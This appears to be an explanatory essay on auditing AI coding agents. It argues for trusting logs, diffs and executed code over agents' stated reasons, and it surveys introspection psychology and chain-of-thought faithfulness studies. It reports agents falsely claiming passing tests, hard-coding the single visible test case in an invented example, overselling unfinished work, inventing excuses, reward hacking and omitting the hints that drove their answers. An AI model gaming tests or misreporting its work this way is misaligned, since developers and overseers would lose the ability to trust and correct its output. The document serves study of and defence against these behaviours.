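# Auditing AI coding agents by their code and actions rather than their stated reasons

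## The records an agent leaves, and what an audit asks of them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading files, editing code and executing commands until it has finished a programming task. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects have adopted such agents, uses nearly the same definition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer gives the agent a bug report or feature request, often works on something else, and comes back to a message describing what the agent did.

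Auditing an agent means using the records of a finished session to work out what happened and whether to accept the result. The model wrote some of those records, and ordinary software logged the rest while the model worked. How far an auditor can rely on a record depends a lot on which of the two produced it.

### How an agent works through a task

On its own, a language model can only take in and produce text, so a surrounding program carries out actions such as opening a file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this program the harness, and some researchers call it the scaffold.

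*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, general instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory, or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it returns a message, the loop stops and control goes back to the user.

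In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small teaching agent called Ark, whose entire loop takes only 18 lines of Python. One line gets the model's next tool request, another runs the tool, and a third adds the request and its result to a running list. Under Ark's standing instructions, the model must reply with a thought, an action and the action's input, and must never write an "observation", the usual name in this format for a tool's output. This rule is sensible because a model can produce convincing test output as easily as any other text. The model must also not claim that it has applied its patch.

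Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude Code loop describes a short session in which the user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model requests the source file and the test file, then an edit and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. Finally, the model writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now," with no tool call, and the session ends.

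The closing sentence in that session is true, but the harness would also have stopped if it were false. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, and no step in the basic cycle compares the closing text with the test output a few lines above it.

### What remains afterwards

| Record | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | The model writes it |
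| Chain of thought | Reasoning text that comes before an answer or an act | The model writes it; users often see only a summary |
| Work report | The closing message, or the description on a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project), with what the agent did and what resulted | The model writes it |
| Action log | Each tool call and its result | The harness records it |
| Diff | The exact lines of code that the change adds and removes | The model chooses the lines; version-control software usually computes the diff |
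| Running code | What the program does on a given input | Anyone can produce it by executing the program |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, call the plan and the report "narration" and contrast them with the log, which the harness, not the agent, writes as the calls happen. Chain of thought is also narration, as is any other text that gives a stated reason, meaning the agent's account of why it did something, whether written before or after the act. Stated reasons also appear in code comments and commit messages, so a diff can contain narration too.

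The log also needs careful reading, because the harness records each command and its output, but the model chooses the command. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan, so a plan can appear in the log as a tool call. The entry proves that the agent filed a plan, but not that it followed one. Similarly, if an agent runs a command that only prints "all tests pass", the log entry will end with those words, and a reader has to look at the command as well as the output to see what happened. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), a paper on designing software whose behaviour people can read, describes it as a problem that the record of an agent's conduct comes largely from the agent itself. For measurements, it recommends taking recorded values from execution and never from the agent's description of what it observed, which is also a good rule for reading logs.

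Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine, where the agent also runs commands. In principle, an agent with enough access could alter that file. Anthropic lets developers mirror the transcripts to their own storage, and anyone worried about tampering would want such a copy.

Auditors outside Anthropic and OpenAI usually have only one model's summary of another's chain of thought, and often have nothing to read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model summarizes it, and recent Claude models return the summary only if the user asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with the raw reasoning withheld and a summary available on request. Codex sessions include the full reasoning, but it is encrypted. Of the 5,851 real developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied,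 only 670 contained any thinking text, and its median length was 40 characters.

So the work report is the record most people read. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) call pull request descriptions the main channel between agents and human reviewers. When a description and the code disagreed, the most common fault was that the description described changes the agent had not made. Reports are also very short compared with the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions had a median of 59 actions and four claims.

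The model that writes the report sometimes no longer has the whole log in its context. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a second run of the loop with its own context. The main agent gets back only the subagent's closing summary, so its report on that part of the work relies on that summary.

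### An invented example

Suppose a project has a function, parse_duration, that turns strings such as "45m" into a number of seconds. Someone asks an agent to make it handle compound strings such as "1h30m", which should give 5,400. This example is invented, and the code is deliberately tiny. The old version looks like this:

```python
UNITS = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}

def parse_duration(text):
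    match = re.match(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
    return int(match.group(1)) * UNITS[match.group(2)]
```

The function finds a number and a unit letter at the start of the string, multiplies, and stops. It reads the first unit only, so "1h30m" comes out as 3,600. The project has one test that the agent can see, and it checks that one string:

```python
def test_compound_duration():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
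```

The agent works for a while and hands back this diff, in which a plus sign marks an added line:

```diff
 def parse_duration(text):
+    if text == "1h30m":
+        return 5400
     match = re.match(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
     return int(match.group(1)) * UNITS[match.group(2)]
```

Its work report reads: "Compound durations now parse correctly. All tests pass. The cause was a greedy regular expression." (A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, here the part in quotation marks after re.match. A greedy one takes as much text as it can.)

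### What was done, whether it works, and why

An auditor who opens this pull request can ask what the agent did, whether parse_duration now does what the user wanted, and why the agent wrote that branch. These questions require different evidence, but people often treat them as one, partly because a work report covers all three together.

The log and the diff show what an agent did, while running the code shows whether the result works. Neither check can replace the other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a real case in which an agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, although every command it had run was a text search through the test files and no test had run. The code could still be fine, and the tests might well have passed if anyone had run them, but nothing in the log supported the agent's statement.

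Why the agent did it is harder to establish, because no log entry records a reason. *Making Software Meaningful* gives the example of a commit, a saved change to the code. The log shows that the agent made the commit, but not whether it was testing an idea it had formed beforehand or supplied the idea later. An auditor has to rely on the agent's own text and on what they can infer from its behaviour, for instance by changing one feature of the task, running the agent again and seeing whether it acts differently.

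How well people can explain code doesn't always match how well it works. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent on an unfamiliar program and scored their results and explanations separately. One developer passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few but explained it well. The two scores agreed for the other eight, so this is only a caution from a very small sample, and it concerns human understanding of the code rather than a model's account of itself.

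When a reviewer is deciding whether to merge a single change, the agent's reason for it often matters less than the log and the code. If the log is in order and the code does what it should on every input anyone cares about, the reviewer can merge the change without knowing why the agent wrote it that way. The reason matters more for predicting what the agent will do on the next task, or on inputs that nobody tested, because that depends on what drove its behaviour. *Making Software Meaningful* adds the question of whether the agent had the right to do what it did, which a reviewer can largely answer from the log once somebody has written down the permissions.

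### Accurate reports and faithful explanations

A work report is accurate if the log, code and test results support its claims, while an explanation is faithful if it names what caused the behaviour. A report can describe the work accurately and still give false reasons for it. Suppose an agent reports that it installed library A, changed four files and ran the tests successfully, and that it chose A over another library for speed. The log confirms the actions, but the agent chose A because a stray comment in the code mentioned it. The report is then accurate about the work, but the explanation is unfaithful, and a reviewer checking the four files would not notice. An agent may also give its real reason for skipping a step but miscount the files it changed.

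Papers use "unfaithful" in different ways, which can mislead readers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) apply it to reports that make false or unsupported claims about the agent's actions and results, which we call inaccurate here. They found at least one such claim in over a third of the 435 reports they annotated. They also separate accuracy from success at the task, since an agent can accurately report unfinished work or wrongly describe work it has finished.

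One of their categories, faulty technical explanations, is close to the border between accuracy and faithfulness. In one session, an agent was trying to find out why an application played no sound. A subagent had suggested that a certain audio component might not be receiving data. The final report stated as fact that the component's stream carried none, though nothing the agent had observed singled that component out. An auditor can check a claim like this against the program, so it counts towards accuracy. It is usually also the reason the agent gives for the repair it chose, so it bears on faithfulness too. The same is true of the sentence about the greedy regular expression. Anyone can test what it says about the old parse_duration by reading two lines of code, but checking whether it explains why the agent added a branch for "1h30m" requires another kind of evidence.

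### The position and its main rival

An auditor should base the verdict on the code and the recorded actions, and use the agent's stated reasons to decide where to look. Those reasons sometimes identify the fault directly, but they do not count as proof until something other than the agent's own text supports them.

The main rival view is that written reasoning is itself strong evidence, and that an auditor who gives it less weight loses the best available evidence of what an agent was trying to do. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a moderate version of this view, proposing that agents fill in structured records of their reasoning as they work. The paper concedes that an agent may make up a coherent story after the fact or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. It argues that such records are still far more useful than none, and compares them to doctors'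 case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported but which both professions rely on for audit.

The comparison has some force, but the paper's own proposal for validating the records includes checking whether agents that report ruling out a fault in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, actually ran any DNS checks. This tests the agents' words against the log, and in such cases the two views hardly differ. They differ when the reasoning mentions an intention that no recorded action confirms or contradicts. The rival view would have the auditor count that text towards the verdict, while the position taken here would have the auditor look for other evidence.

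## Why an account of one's own decisions can be wrong

A stated reason can be false even when nobody means to deceive. The process that writes the explanation may have no access to whatever produced the action. Training may have rewarded finished-looking work and convincing text more than true reports. A short explanation also has to leave out most of a large computation, so it can mislead even if every sentence is correct. Psychologists have studied the access problem in people for about fifty years, and their experiments are still among the clearest examples of plausible explanations that get the cause wrong.

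### Good reasons and actual causes

A person can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), and argued that the reason that explains an act is the one that caused it. Suppose an agent picked library A because of a stray comment in the code, then reported that it had picked A for speed. If A really is the faster library, speed justifies the choice, and a reviewer has no ground for objecting to it. But speed did not cause the choice, so if the next stray comment names a slow library, the agent may well pick that one too.

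Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar distinction for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, but that does not make it faithful. They warned against measuring faithfulness by asking people to judge an explanation's quality, because people can only judge whether it sounds right. Many reviewers would probably accept the sentence about the greedy regular expression in the parse_duration report, because greedy patterns cause many parsing bugs, though they did not cause this one.

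### People who named the wrong cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

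In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might later have to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

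People also named causes that had no detectable effect. The researchers gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted an effect much like the one readers reported.

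Readers who read the passage and readers who only imagined reading it gave the same account of its influence, so both groups were probably drawing on a general idea of what moves readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behavior this way, by judging whether something is a plausible cause of what they did. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible.

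A language model has learned from a vast number of human explanations, so it can offer many plausible causes for what it did. A greedy regular expression is the kind of cause people often give for code like the agent's special-case branch. The agent more likely added the branch because the only visible test used the string "1h30m", but that reason would be much stranger to find in a work report.

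### What a model can do without writing it down

A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima can answer "the sol" without writing "Peru". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models handle such questions in stages. Early layers identify the linking item, here Peru, and later layers use it to find the answer. Models also take shortcuts, using an association learned in training to go straight from the first item to the answer. In one study covered by the survey, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded questions open to such shortcuts. A model could give the explanation "Lima is the capital of Peru, and Peru uses the sol" after either process, so a reader could not tell from it which one had taken place.

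Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues from findings like these that researchers should look for a model's reasoning in its internal states by default, and treat the written version as a partial view of it. Part of the evidence is that researchers can use internal states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning. Wang calls this position a working hypothesis and allows for exceptions, mainly tasks in which the answer depends on the written steps.

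When a model explains an earlier decision, it can use internal values computed from the earlier text, as long as that text is in its context. But the model's basic design does not force the explanation to use the values that affected the decision. Theory alone cannot settle how well models can report on their own internal states, and researchers have begun to test this.

### Reasons for choices people had not made

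The detergent study can't identify which students were wrong about their reasons. If the cue raised the rate of "Tide" answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and for them a mother's shopping habits may have been the true reason. The data show only that the students' explanations, taken as a group, left out the cue's effect.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants objected on the spot in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting every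 form of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26% of the swaps. They were no more likely to detect a swap when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar.

The rest mostly gave reasons. Independent raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. Some explanations fitted only the switched face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the new photograph. Others fitted only the original choice, such as one that mentioned a smile when the new face was solemn. Traces of the real decision therefore remained in some accounts, but their tone did not distinguish them from the others.

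### What the critics found

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their own work. The hidden influences they studied were often only one cause among several, so people who named another cause may have been partly right. Some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson also questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, so someone trained to watch a decision as it happened might do better. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, added that the statistical tests were unsuitable and that the theory, as stated, could not be proved false. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings but have no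 idea that their position affected the choice. Introspection could then still reveal the process, but this is little help to an auditor, who usually wants to know the causes.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Earlier research had usually found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights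 from a participant's choices, and these observers were clearly less accurate than the participants. This gap is evidence against the view that people explain their own choices only as an outsider would.

The conditions favoured accurate reports, however, because participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the questionnaire listed all nine attributes. Taken with the older studies, the result suggests that people report fairly well on influences they are paying attention to and poorly on ones that nobody would think to mention. The influences that most worry an auditor, such as a stray comment or the exact string in a test, tend to be the second kind.

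Choice blindness is also weaker evidence than it once seemed. A replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that participants reported only 16.9% of switches immediately, but 75% of participants had mentioned at least one by the time the experimenters had asked a general question about problems with the task. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions with 64 people, measured their pupils, and later asked them to pick out the switched pairs. Participants correctly identified 135 of the 206 switches they had not reported (65.5%), and their pupils had widened at switched pictures whether or not they spoke up. They identified 83% of the unreported switches for colour photographs but only 29% for faces, which the original experiment used. Picking out pairs afterwards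 is an indirect measure of what people noticed at the time, because it also depends on memory.

If people often notice the switch, we learn less from the experiments about how well they know their own choices. Even then, their explanations can mislead a reader, because someone can give a fluent reason while knowing it is not the real one. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never objected during the task, but all ten later said they had noticed the switches. Most had assumed the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for the picture in front of them.

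### When training rewards the appearance of success

After learning from text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a judge model or a person, and none of these checks everything about an attempt.

Suppose an agent has skipped part of a task and scores 0 if its report admits this. If the report hides the gap, the agent scores 1 when the grader misses it and loses *p* points when the grader catches it. If the grader catches a hidden gap with probability *d*, hiding it scores (1 − *d*) − *dp* on average, which is more than 0 whenever *d* is below 1/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 4 points, the grader must catch more than one in five hidden gaps before admitting the gap scores better on average. A grader could easily fall short of that where the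 work is hard to check, and training would then favour the misleading report even though nobody intended it.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, a tendency Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. It said it had not carried out the conversion only when Greenblatt asked directly.

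Some of the false statements were reasons the model gave for its decisions. When a reviewing agent pointed out unfinished work, the model sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. When questioned about this, it wrote that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this confession little more weight than another AI's reading of the same transcript, because the model's insight into itself is probably too poor to justify more. That seems right, and the same caution applies to confessions in general, because they are also stated reasons.

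The evidence for this account is mostly the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with impressions from other users. Greenblatt often gave the models very hard tasks and let them run unattended for long periods, and expects much less trouble in ordinary, closely supervised programming. It was not always clear whether an agent was misbehaving or unable to do the work. The proposed cause is a guess about training, which Greenblatt could not test by training models differently. Greenblatt also estimated a 70% or so chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, so later models may not behave the same way.

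The mechanism is also disputed. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that the behaviours look like reflexes, since they persist with users who plainly dislike them and do not adapt as they would if the agent were pursuing reward. Greenblatt similarly suspects that the cause is more a jumble of habits that did well in training than a single coherent aim. The distinction hardly matters for checking a single report, but it matters more for stopping the behaviour, because telling an agent that honest reports are welcome may do little against a reflex.

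### What a short account leaves out

Even with full access to its own reasoning and perfect incentives to report it accurately, an agent would leave nearly everything out of a report of a few sentences. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) suggest that one reason people don't know themselves better is that there may be too much to keep in mind at once. Omissions are harmless if what remains gives the right idea, but they can also mislead. Suppose an agent tries three repairs for a crash. The first two break other tests, the crash stops after the third, and the agent reports, "Fixed the crash by adding a lock around the cache." The report is accurate, but most readers will also infer that the agent found out why the program crashed, when it only knows that the crash stopped after the change.

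A short account also has to put events in some order, and the plan's order is an easy one to use. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans are resources people use when they act, but do not control the action step by step. Her best-known example is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids from above and plans a route down. Once in the water, the canoeist has to respond to the current, even if that means departing from the plan. Afterwards, the canoeist can easily describe the descent as if it had followed the plan. Suchman held that much of the apparent orderliness of planned action comes from this kind of reconstruction.

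Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recount that defenders of the older view disagreed, arguing that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because under either view an account given afterwards can make the work seem more orderly than it was. In real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports drifted towards the plan when the work departed from it.

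### Why people still ask each other for reasons

One objection is that people also invent reasons for their decisions without realizing it, yet programmers still ask colleagues why they wrote code a certain way. If unreliable self-knowledge doesn't disqualify a human programmer's reasons, disqualifying an agent's seems unfair, or at least inconsistent.

Asking for a reason keeps much of its value even if the answer is not a true account of how the decision was made. A colleague who says "I kept the old function because two other teams call it" has made a commitment, so others can check whether the teams do call it and object if the colleague deletes the function next week. An agent's reason can work the same way within a session. If it says "I will leave the public interface alone", reviewers can check the diff against that statement, whatever led the model to write it.

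An agent's answers can also show an auditor where to look. Greenblatt often found that an agent that hadn't mentioned any problems would name a serious flaw when asked whether there were any. These answers were valuable because a person could then confirm the flaw in the work itself. An auditor who treats a stated reason as a hypothesis may lose some time checking a false one, but won't base the verdict on it.

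An explanation does less to establish responsibility when it comes from a coding agent than when it comes from a programmer. A programmer's explanation of a risky change helps establish who is responsible if it goes wrong, and the prospect of being held responsible gives the programmer some reason to be careful. A coding agent has no job or reputation to lose. The developer who accepts the change, or the company that deployed the agent, is responsible instead, and the agent's assurance that the change was safe is a poor defence if nobody checked.

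### Where the comparison with people is weak

The human studies show that an explanation can be sincere, fluent and false, but they don't measure how common such explanations are in models, which differ from people in structure and history. Experiments that plant hints in prompts have measured this directly, and their results should count for far more than any inference from the human studies.

A model's chain of thought is in one respect better evidence than the explanations Nisbett and Wilson asked people for after the fact, because it comes before the answer and can help produce it. A model that writes down an intermediate result and then uses it has recorded that part of its reasoning. But the advantage over outside observers that Morris and colleagues found in people may not exist in a system that learned to explain itself largely by imitating human explanations. Greenblatt remarks that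 a human colleague who oversold work as these agents did would seem pathologically dishonest, but adds that traits that go together in people may not go together in an AI. By the same reasoning, an agent's frankness about one mistake doesn't show that it will be frank about the next.

The most important practical difference between a model and a shopper is that we can rerun the model's decision with one detail changed and no memory of the first run. Anyone with the prompt and access to the same version can come very close to this, as many times as they like. With a coding agent, for example, an auditor can change the comment that mentions library A, run the task again, and see which library the agent picks. An experimenter can't do the same with a shopper, who may remember the first visit even if the stockings are in a new order. We ask people for their reasons partly because we have so few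 other ways to find out why they made a choice.

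## Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning includes the real cause of its answer only if they know that cause, and the easiest way to know it is to plant one. In the usual experiment, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, then check whether the answer changes to the hinted option and whether the hint appears in the model's chain of thought. Most published claims that written reasoning is unfaithful are based on tests of this kind.

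### How the test works

Suppose a model answers C to a four-option question. The researcher asks the same question in a new conversation and adds a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is A." If the model now answers A, the hint probably changed its answer, because nothing else in the prompt is different. A judge model then reads the chain of thought and decides whether the model gave the hint as a reason. The researcher reports how often the model gave the hint as a reason, leaving out questions where the answer stayed at C or moved to B or D.

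Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. Models began to favour A on new questions and wrote explanations defending that answer without mentioning the pattern. Biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

In the same year, Lanham et al. edited the reasoning instead of the question in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added mistakes to a model's chain of thought, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Bentham et al. later reproduced some of the trends across model sizes in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. But after correcting for models' preferences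 for certain answer options, they found that the faithfulness measure rose and fell largely with accuracy, so it may not have measured faithfulness at all.

### Correcting for chance

Models don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so some answers change to the hinted option by chance. The hint didn't cause these changes, so the model has no reason to mention it, and counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by looking at how often answers changed to options that weren't hinted at.

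Take only the questions on which the model's first answer was not the hinted option. Let *s* be the number of answers that move to the hint, *r* the number that move to some other option, and *n* the number of options per question. If stray answers are equally likely to land on any option, luck accounts for about *r*/(*n* − 2) of the *s* moves. The share of those moves that the hint really caused is then

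*α* = 1 − *r* / ((*n* − 2)*s*)

If *v* is the share of the *s* answers in which the model credits the hint, the corrected score is *v*/*α*, capped at 1.

For example, suppose there are 100 such questions with four options each. With the hint added, 60 answers stay the same, 30 change to the hinted option and 10 change to one of the two remaining options. Those two options each gain about 5 answers through random variation, so about 5 of the changes to the hinted option were probably random too, and the hint caused the other 25. *α* is therefore 25/30, or 0.83. If the model credits the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the raw rate is 33% and the corrected rate is 10/25, or 40%.

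The assumption about stray answers fails when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong the first time often gets it right on a second try without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time in one later test, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, avoids most of this problem by using wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly. A model is unlikely to guess the particular wrong answer in the hint.

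The test discards every case in which a hint affects the reasoning but doesn't change the answer, and no correction fixes this. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the Anthropic paper, notes that a hint can radically change how a person thinks about a problem even if they end up giving the same answer.

### What Anthropic found in 2025

Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The planted hints included a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answer.

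On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as the message about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's rate was 44% lower in relative terms on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, an easier set covering many school and university subjects, and R1's was 32% lower.

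The researchers hoped that a model would mention hints more often if it had to rely more on its written reasoning, so they trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems and rewarded correct answers. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA despite much more training.

Another experiment was about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers planted hints to wrong answers and rewarded the model for giving those answers. It learned to take the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often it wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead. In an example from Anthropic, the hint for a question about what increases the risk of cancer points to fish, and the model argues for fish without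 mentioning the hint.

This is the result that should most concern auditors of coding agents, because those agents' training can reward shortcuts too. But the researchers had set out to teach the model this habit, and the whole study used quiz questions with rather artificial hints. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing any reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a problem needs one. A model can copy an answer from a hint without a scratchpad, so the hint may never appear in its chain of thought.

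### Newer models

A 2026 replication on thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic, found that all thirty still followed some hints. This contradicted what Anthropic had written during 2025 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It had said that recent Claude models had largely stopped using the hints, which would have left little to measure. The newer Claude models did follow hints less than the older ones had. A snippet of grading code that gave away the expected answer had by far the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer had almost none.

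Every model credited wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from the problem with chance described above, and it shrank to 19 points when the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a more extreme result from a test on logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible reason is that a model can usually find a good argument for a right answer without mentioning the hint. If coding agents behave similarly, an agent that copies a working fix from an old branch may be especially likely to present it as its own diagnosis.

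The figures for right hints are uncertain because a right hint can only change a wrong answer, and some models had as few as 11 wrong answers in one of the two question sets. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints, but the summaries may have left some mentions out. An automated research system ran the experiments based on a human's ideas, and the author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

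Researchers can read the full reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young tested twelve of them on 498 questions and collected 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. The share in which the model credited the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models credited a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had picked that option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

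Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords from the hints. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have noticed. The gap could also arise because models leave most of their working out of their answers, as people do. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer, as most reviewers of coding agents do, will miss most of the mentions.

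### How much depends on the judge

Published rates for the same model differ so much that it is hard to tell what they measure. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time. Young's figure for R1 was 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the scoring method.

| Test of DeepSeek R1 | How the researchers scored it | Rate |
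|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judge model, averaged over all hint types | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Whether R1 described the cue's influence | 59% |
| Young | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young | Keyword search, then a panel of three judge models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were also worded more explicitly than Anthropic's, so the scoring cannot explain all of the difference. To isolate the effect of scoring, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A keyword search alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%, the search followed by the panel gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

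Most of the disagreement was about whether mentioning a hint counts as acknowledging it. A model might write "the professor favours A, but let me check" and then argue for A. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a stricter judge does so only if the answer depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the panel method put the acknowledgement rate at 97.3% and Sonnet put it at 53.9%. The two methods disagreed on 885 of these answers, and Sonnet was the one that found no real acknowledgement in all but two of them.

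The thirty-model replication had the same problem. R1 looked far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to theirs when the judge was the older Claude 3 Opus. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study. The change of judge cannot explain that difference, and the researchers found no other explanation.

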